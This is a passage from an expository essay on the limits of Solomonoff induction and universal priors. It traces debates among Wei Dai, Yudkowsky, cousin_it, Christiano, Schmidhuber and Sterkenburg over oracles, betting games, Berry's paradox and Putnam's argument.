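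A computable agent might have a precisely defined probability distribution that no program can compute. It may still be able to prove that option A has a higher expected utility than option B without calculating either utility. If asked for a forecast, it could write "1/BB(100)" instead of a decimal. Dai thought that this should count as a belief, and that the log-loss guarantee applied only because it required forecasts to be written in a form that a program can evaluate.

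Yudkowsky at first didn't see what this added. He asked whether Dai wanted to admit probability distributions that were computable but inconsistent, and how an agent with no decisive advantage in prediction could have one in decisions. Demski suggested that Dai's distributions were incompletely specified, because the agent's logic could prove only some of the facts about them. He found it interesting that an agent could know how a utility compares with a probability it can't compute, but hard to see how this would lead to action when the utility itself is unknown.

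Dai answered that the agent can act if it can prove which option is better. If no proof exists that either C or D is better, the agent would need a theory of mathematical uncertainty, which he said he didn't have. A week later he noticed a similar idea in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Dai wanted a machine that would also act on likely but unproven improvements, since people can do this.

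Readers pointed out a flaw in his example when he repeated the idea on LessWrong. BB(100) is a single whole number, so some program prints it, and the universal prior can use that program. Only the function as a whole is uncomputable. Dai changed the example to BB(2^100). A program that prints this number needs something like 2^100 states, so the prior gives it a tiny weight, while a person can refer to the number with a few symbols and take it seriously.

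Yudkowsky came to find part of the argument potentially convincing. He allowed that an agent which represented its beliefs in logic and lived in a universe with hypercomputers might make better decisions when it could infer which option had the higher expected utility. He did not think it would make better predictions of what it would experience. Dai continued to say that it could, if it was allowed to write its predictions in symbols. They disagreed partly about what counts as a prediction, and the point about decisions doesn't depend on that.

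### cousin_it's games

In 2011 a LessWrong contributor who posts as cousin_it compared three ways of scoring the same contest. In *does solomonoff always win*, a person and a Solomonoff predictor face a sequence of bits that may be uncomputable:

- Game 1 uses the log score. The person can't win by more than a constant, even if they know how the sequence is defined.
- In game 2, both start with the same sum of money and may bet any part of what they have on the next bit at even odds.
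- Game 3 is Dai's game with money. A correct guess wins a dollar, a wrong one loses a dollar, and debts are allowed.

Game 2 is equivalent to game 1. A player who divides all their money between the two bits in proportion to their probabilities has, after n rounds, 2^n times the probability they gave to the whole sequence. The inequality behind the log-loss guarantee therefore ensures that the predictor has at least w(i) times the money of rival i. In game 3, by contrast, an adversarial sequence makes the predictor lose a dollar every round. Either "always 0" or "always 1" is right each round, so after any number of rounds at least one of these rules has not lost money.

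A commenter objected that game 3 counts against every rival method too, while game 1 favours only Solomonoff induction. cousin_it replied that Yudkowsky could dismiss game 3 only if hostile sequences were rare. Showing that they are rare requires a prior over all possible sequences, including uncomputable ones, and nobody had one.

### Guessing at random

Paul Christiano, who later became known for his research on AI alignment, suggested letting the player randomise. His method, multiplicative weights, keeps a score for strategies rather than for hypotheses about the world:

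1. Give each computable strategy i a starting weight w(i), with the weights adding up to at most one.
2. In each round, pick a strategy at random, with a chance proportional to its current weight, and make the guess it recommends.
3. Multiply the weight of every strategy that guessed wrong by 1 − η, where η is a small positive number.

If strategy i makes L_i errors, then for η up to one half:

expected errors ≤ (1 + η) L_i + ln(1/w(i))/η

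The bound holds because the total weight shrinks whenever the player is likely to be wrong. If the chance of an error in some round is p, the total is multiplied by 1 − ηp. But the total can never fall below the weight of strategy i alone, w(i)(1 − η)^L_i, and comparing this lower limit with the product of the factors from each round gives the bound.

A strategy with a weight of 2^-100 that breaks even in game 3 makes 500,000 errors in a million rounds. With η = 0.01, the bound's first term is 505,000 and its second is about 6,931, so on average the randomised player makes at most 511,931 errors and loses at most about $23,900. The deterministic predictor loses $1,000,000 against the being. The bound holds even if the being knows all the weights, as long as it can't foresee the random picks.

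Christiano wrote that the method would do as well as the best computable strategy "to within a constant". The bound is weaker than that, because the term ηL_i grows with the number of errors. Reducing η to 0.001 shrinks that term but raises the bound's other term to about 69,315. The method offers less benefit for log loss. A commenter on *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* pointed out that Solomonoff induction does only a constant worse than multiplicative weights over the computable predictors.

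A version of the method for graded payoffs also works in the Busy Beaver betting game. The rule "always bet on 1" misses one prize for each 0 and otherwise makes the best choice. If that rule has a weight of at least 2^-100, the randomised player expects to fall behind it by at most 0.01 for each 0 that has appeared, plus 6,931. This is tiny compared with the winnings from runs as long as BB(8). Dai's game is therefore a much bigger problem for an agent that turns Solomonoff's probabilities directly into bets than for one that learns which strategies pay.

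The method fails when one choice has permanent consequences. In cousin_it's example, the player first picks 1 or −1, then the universe does the same, and the player receives the product of the two numbers in every later round. Whatever odds the player uses for the first pick, the universe can make the expected income zero or negative, even though some very simple strategy would have gained a dollar every round. cousin_it also found a guarantee for any game in which total winnings can't go below zero. If the player chooses one computable strategy at random at the start and follows it forever, the expected winnings are at least w(i) times those of strategy i. This guarantee is very weak when w(i) is as small as 2^-100.

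### Is any strategy the best of its own kind?

Solomonoff's mixture is lower semicomputable, which multiplicative weights may not be. This means that a program can compute ever better estimates of its probabilities from below, but can't determine how close they are. The mixture also does as well as every other lower semicomputable predictor, up to a constant factor. Similarly, *Algorithmic randomness and splitting of supermartingales* (2008) explains that in betting games like game 2, the lower semicomputable strategies include one that is maximal up to a constant factor.

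In *A math problem I’m trying to figure out now*, cousin_it asked whether game 3 has such a strategy. Formally, a strategy is described by its winnings M after each finite sequence of bits. M starts at zero and rises by at most one per bit, and its average over the two possible next bits never exceeds its current value. The problem is whether there is a lower semicomputable M that stays within a constant of every other such M on every sequence.

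A commenter proposed a counterexample using the rules "always 0" and "always 1". On a random sequence, one rule's lead over the other repeatedly moves away from zero and returns. To keep up with both rules, M would have to gain a dollar at every step away from zero, but it can't predict when the lead will turn back, so it should lose a little on each round trip. Both the commenter and cousin_it doubted this argument because a random walk can take so long to return to zero. cousin_it took the problem to MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, and reported back with praise for the site.

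No player can stay within a constant of both rules, and an averaging argument proves it. Suppose M stays within a constant c of both. Then on every sequence, M is at least the absolute difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s, minus c. Averaged over all sequences of n bits, that difference is about 0.8√n. But the average of M can never be above its starting value of zero, so c would have to be at least about 80 for 10,000 bits and 800 for a million. This bound grows without limit, so no constant is large enough. The proof doesn't assume that M is computable, so the result holds even for a player with a hypercomputer.

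cousin_it had also been willing to settle for a strategy whose extra losses are a fraction of the rival's, provided that the fraction can be made as small as one likes. Multiplicative weights achieves this, but over the lower semicomputable strategies cousin_it could show only that a program can approximate the result, not that it can do so from below. The averaging proof doesn't rule out a strategy in the class that meets this weaker standard.

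## The search for a wider prior, 2005 to 2026

If the universal prior has no hypothesis in which the black box works, the obvious fix is to add one. Dai considered this in his first post in 2005 and found that each wider prior leaves out something new. In 2009 he gave a short argument that every prior anyone could define has this problem. Philosophers had known a similar argument since 1963, but had used it against a different target.

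### Oracles above oracles

Suppose an ordinary computer has a halting oracle attached, so that its programs can check at any point whether an ordinary program halts. A prior over these stronger programs includes the black box as one of its simplest hypotheses, because a very short program can pass each question to the oracle and print the answer. With this prior, the AI in Dai's story could come to believe the aliens.

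But the stronger programs have their own halting problem, which none of them can solve, by the same proof as for ordinary programs. The new prior therefore gives zero probability to a second kind of box, which tells whether programs with access to the first box halt. Adding the second box creates a need for a third, and so on without end. Dai concluded that whatever kind of computer defines the prior, the prior rules out every more powerful kind.

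A LessWrong reader later suggested the simpler repair of giving "impossible" things a low but nonzero probability and reserving some probability for ideas nobody has had yet. Another reader replied that a "none of the above" hypothesis makes no specific predictions, so Bayes' rule can't update it.

### Definitions instead of programs

Dai had earlier proposed to the everything-list that they skip the whole ladder of computers. His set-theoretic universal measure, or STUM, counts definitions instead of programs. An object is simple if a short expression in the formal language of set theory picks it out, whether or not a program could produce it. If the language has n symbols, each definition that is l symbols long adds n^-l to the object's measure. With 16 symbols, a definition of length 10 would add 16^-10, or about one in a trillion. (The coding must ensure that no definition is the beginning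 of another, or the total would be infinite.)

The set of all programs that halt has a short definition in set theory. So does the corresponding set for programs with a halting oracle, and so does the set at each higher level. STUM therefore gives a positive measure to every box in the regress.

Dai thought STUM formalised induction much better, but he also found a gap in it. The aliens might offer a device that decides whether any statement of set theory is true. He considered such a device very unlikely but not completely impossible, yet STUM gives it a measure of zero because its answers cannot be defined in the language of set theory.

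The reason is that no sufficiently strong formal language can define truth for its own sentences. The logician Alfred Tarski proved this theorem, which Dai cited in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose that set theory had a formula True(s) that held for exactly the true sentences. Sentences can refer to themselves through a numerical code, so a logician could write a sentence L equivalent to "not True(L)". If L is true, True(L) holds, which makes L false. If L is false, True(L) fails, which makes L true. Both cases are contradictory, so no such formula exists. A richer language can define truth for set theory, and so can describe the device, but it can't define truth for itself, which moves the regress from computers to languages.

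It is also unclear how anyone would use such a prior. A commenter in 2012 asked about the definition "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute. Dai answered that the definition should add to the measure of 0 if the hypothesis is true and of 1 if it is false, even though nobody knows which. He compared this to the ordinary universal prior, which nobody can compute either, and thought that a general theory of mathematical uncertainty might solve both problems. People already have to act without such a theory. Someone deciding whether to look for a fast algorithm has to take a view on whether P equals NP, which might also be undecidable.

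### Programs that revise their output

A smaller extension of the prior was already available. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber considered programs that, unlike those in Solomonoff's setting, can change bits they have already printed, as long as each bit eventually settles.

One of Schmidhuber's examples is a universe whose apparently random events are determined by the halting problem. The n-th random bit is 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 otherwise. To produce these bits, a program can write 0 everywhere, run all programs in parallel, and change a 0 to a 1 whenever the corresponding program halts. Each bit changes at most once, so the output settles on the answers that a halting oracle would give, although no observer can tell when a 0 is final.

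A prior over programs that may revise their output gives a positive probability to a complete table of correct halting answers, which is enough to handle Dai's original black box. It also captures structure that the universal prior misses. An ordinary program needs about n bits to print the first n digits of omega, while a program that may revise its output needs a length that grows only logarithmically with n.

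Widening the prior makes it harder to compute. Schmidhuber first allowed only revisions that move the output later in alphabetical order. The resulting prior dominates Solomonoff's, and a program can still approximate the probabilities it gives to finite strings, but the estimates may go down as well as up. Allowing any revision gives a still wider prior. Some programs then never settle, and no program can determine which ones, even if it may keep revising its answer, so no program can approximate this prior. The prior would again give zero probability to a device that identified the programs that settle.

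Schmidhuber's paper includes a proof by Hutter that there is no widest prior among those a program can approximate, which rules out such a prior as a compromise. Every approximable prior fails to dominate some other approximable prior. Schmidhuber thought that one could reject a prior that nobody can describe. He found it most plausible to use a narrower prior instead, one that favours whatever computers can produce quickly.

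Demski brought up Schmidhuber's widest distribution in the 2009 discussion on One Logic. He thought an agent might approximate part of it by using a theorem prover to show that as many programs as possible settle. But he wasn't sure whether this would differ significantly from approximating Solomonoff's prior.

### Berry's paradox

The argument that started that discussion comes from Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words" seems to define that number in thirteen. Dai replaced definability with probability. He also needed an extremely small number with a short name, and chose 1/3^^^3. In this notation, 3^^^2 is 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, the same tower that set the limit for the fake oracle.

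Let P be any probability distribution over the whole numbers. Since the probabilities add up to one, some numbers must have a probability below 1/3^^^3. Let x be the smallest of them. The phrase "the least x with P(x) < 1/3^^^3" is a short description of x. If it takes 1,000 bits to write out, including the definition of P, a prior that rewards short descriptions should give x a probability of around 2^-1000, which is far larger than 1/3^^^3. P doesn't, so P is not a truly universal prior.

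Demski asked whether the argument depended on the assumption that only the length of a description matters. Dai replied with a second version that requires only that a universal prior dominate every other prior. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let x_n be the least x with P(x) < 1/3^^^n. Then define a new distribution P′:

P′(x_n) = 1/3^n

P′(x) = c·P(x) for every other x

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. (If the same number is x_n for several values of n, we can count only the smallest.) P′ gives x_2 a probability of at least 1/9, while P gives it less than one in 7.6 trillion. The ratio P′(x_n)/P(x_n) is at least 3^^^n/3^n, which grows without limit, so P doesn't dominate P′. Solomonoff's prior provably dominates every prior in its own class, so if P is Solomonoff's prior, P′ is outside that class.

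Demski first responded that x might be ill-defined. Tarski's theorem leads to a hierarchy of languages, each of which can define truth for the ones below, and Demski thought that x referred to all levels at once. Dai answered that x is at most one level above any particular well-defined P. Talking about every P together might cause trouble, he said, but he would still have "an easy way to shoot down any particular well-defined candidate". Demski agreed. He expected that a real solution to the older paradoxes would solve this one too, or at least explain why it is acceptable.

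When Dai repeated the argument in 2012, a commenter objected that Solomonoff induction wouldn't count the phrase as a description of x, because nobody can use it to compute x. Dai accepted this, but said that a correct formalisation of induction should count it, because nobody can be sure that physics rules out a device that finds x and presents it to us. Such a device is another form of the alien's box, so the first version of the Berry argument will mainly persuade people who already thought that the box deserved some probability. The version about dominance is a theorem either way, but someone who is certain that physics is computable has no reason to want P to dominate P′.

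Others pointed out that a description of x has to include P, so x is only as simple as P. This is correct, but the argument still applies to any prior that a person could write down. A probability as low as 1/3^^^3 would be justified for x only if defining P took far more bits than anyone could ever write, and Solomonoff's prior can be defined in a few lines.

Another reader complained that Dai's method works against every prior and so can't be a reason to prefer one to another. The reader argued that a theory of induction has to forbid some concepts in its descriptions, and that although computability might not be the best limit, Dai hadn't given evidence for a better one. This is a good objection to anyone who proposes a particular replacement, but Dai was claiming more generally that any formalisation of the kinds his arguments covered would have a similar problem. He wanted either a method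 that gives every such device a positive probability or a principled reason for giving some devices none, and he said that neither existed.

### Yudkowsky and second-order logic

Dai's 2012 post applied Tarski's theorem to a proposal, which he associated with Yudkowsky, to base Solomonoff induction on second-order logic. Second-order logic is much more expressive than ordinary logic because it allows statements about all properties of objects as well as about all objects. Dai imagined an alien with a device that decides the truth of any sentence in second-order logic. The device has no finite description in that logic, so a prior based on it would still give the device zero probability.

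Yudkowsky thought the scenario might be at fault. If a device in the universe could answer every question about the universe, someone could ask it whether it will answer "no" to that very question. No consistent universe contains such a device, so an agent is right to give it zero probability. Dai replied that his device answers questions about a logic, not about the universe. Describing a universe that contains the device takes a stronger logic, so the device only reports truths about something simpler than the universe around it.

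Yudkowsky then suggested a hypothesis that the agent could state. The agent would choose a set theory and suppose that the device prints "true" for exactly those sentences that hold in every set. Dai objected, "I still want to be able to hypothesize my device," and gave a sentence on which the two devices differ, "the axioms of this set theory are not all true". On the standard reading, the axioms describe the collection of all sets, which is too large to be a set itself. The sentence therefore holds in every individual set, and Yudkowsky's device prints "true". But if the axioms are true of the whole collection, the sentence is false, and Dai's device prints "false".

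Yudkowsky answered that some collections of sets contain smaller ones that also satisfy the axioms, so the device's answer would depend on which collection it was about. He doubted there was a single largest collection that would determine which one was meant. By then both men had said they were beyond their expertise.

Elsewhere in the discussion, Yudkowsky asked whether it was fair to blame Solomonoff induction for Tarski's result. He argued that even Dai's demand for a method that works "for any formal language" runs into it, because no language in whatever set Dai has in mind can define truth for all of them combined. Dai agreed that the problem affects more than Solomonoff induction. So his complaint is less specific to it, but a problem that every alternative shares still counts against the claim that Solomonoff has solved induction.

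### What Dai drew from the failures

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai had treated the flaw in the prior as a philosophical discovery. He placed it at the end of a line of progress from early work on gambling, through subjective probability and Bayesian updating, to the universal prior. An agent programmed to maximise expected utility with that prior might be highly intelligent, but could never discover the flaw. Dai wondered why people can, since philosophical ability would hardly have helped their ancestors to survive. Perhaps most possible minds have this ability and such agents are unusual, or evolution produced it as a side effect, or humans were just lucky.

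He also asked whether the prior's wrongness is an objective truth. His intuition was that an agent unable to see it is defective, like a person who fails to see a mathematical truth, but he didn't know how to check this. The comparison assumes that the prior is wrong, while the alien story by itself supports only the claim that it might be.

By 2012 Dai was calling Solomonoff induction "clearly on the right track". He asked whether the universal prior, or some generalisation without these gaps, is the "true" prior that an ideal reasoner would have. The alternative he raised was that Solomonoff induction merely works well enough as an approximation to any rational agent. The Berry argument makes the first option hard to defend, because any prior that someone could define has a gap of its own. The guarantee on log loss supports the second, at least for predictions. A later commenter thought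 approximations would do well on most problems. Researchers who search for Busy Beaver numbers find that the great majority of small machines either halt or run forever in some obvious way. The difficult cases are rare, although there is no limit to how difficult they get.

Dai's list of open problems in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) still includes Solomonoff induction. It appears without comment under "problems with specific philosophical and alignment ideas", as does UDASSA, the later name for Finney's combination of the universal distribution and the self-selection assumption. The entry for Solomonoff induction only cites the 2012 post.

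### Putnam's argument and its successors

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to create a logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's version of the argument, a universal method of prediction should eventually learn every computable pattern and should itself be computable.

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, because a program can use the predictor's forecasts to generate a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. The same argument shows that Solomonoff induction can't be computed exactly.

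Sterkenburg presents Solomonoff's approach, which the mathematician Leonid Levin later made rigorous, as an attempt to escape by relaxing the second condition. No computable prior dominates all the others. But if a program only has to approximate the probabilities from below, the wider class does contain a prior that dominates the rest. Unfortunately, a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and a program that approximates both from below doesn't thereby approximate the ratio from below. Sterkenburg proves that no program can, by generalising Putnam's argument:

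1. Suppose that a program could approximate the predictor's probabilities from below.
2. Find a number of 1s after which this program confirms that the predictor gives another 1 a probability above 50%. There must be one, because an endless run of 1s is a computable pattern and the predictor learns it.
3. Write that many 1s, followed by a 0.
4. Repeat the search from there, forever.

The sequence is computable, but the predictor expects a 1 each time a 0 comes next, so it never learns the pattern, which contradicts the assumption that it learns all computable patterns. A program can therefore approximate Solomonoff's predictions only in the weaker sense that its estimates eventually settle, though the next estimate may be no better than the last. If all predictors of this weaker kind count as legitimate methods, Putnam's original proof, with a halting oracle added, shows that none of them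 is universal either. Sterkenburg notes that the two proofs together rule out a universal method at every level of the hierarchy of oracles.

Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's approach fails both conditions for a universal prediction method. The predictor isn't computable, and it is optimal only among an unnatural class of methods that was needed to make the mathematics work. If both conditions really are requirements, the approach can't be defended as the best available compromise, and he concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

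Approximation doesn't avoid the problem. Someone has to stop the calculation to issue a forecast, and if a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth set out in 2023. When critics object that the universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, supporters reply that the different versions converge as data arrive. Supporters also acknowledge that nobody can compute the prior, but say that computers can approximate it. They can't rely on both replies, because two computable approximations need not converge. Each gives zero probability to some computable sequence, to which the other may give positive probability.

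These results support Dai's claim that a stronger oracle only moves the difficulty up a level. But Putnam's difficulty is about methods that someone could use, and the sequences that defeat them are computable. If aliens gave us a working Solomonoff predictor, it would learn every computable pattern, which would satisfy Putnam's first condition. Dai's complaint would remain, because the predictor would still have no hypothesis in which the black box is a halting oracle. Someone certain that physics is computable can dismiss Dai's story but still can't build Putnam's universal method.

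Sterkenburg comes closest to Dai's point when he questions the assumption that all data have a computable source. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, was not under the computability restrictions that statisticians are. Dai looked for a formalism wide enough for anything a person could come to believe. Sterkenburg instead recommends accepting that every usable method makes restrictive assumptions, and examining those assumptions. If a computer could imitate human thinking, then human thinking also makes such assumptions. People could take the aliens' claim seriously, which Solomonoff induction can't do, and still never learn some computable pattern that Solomonoff induction would eventually find.
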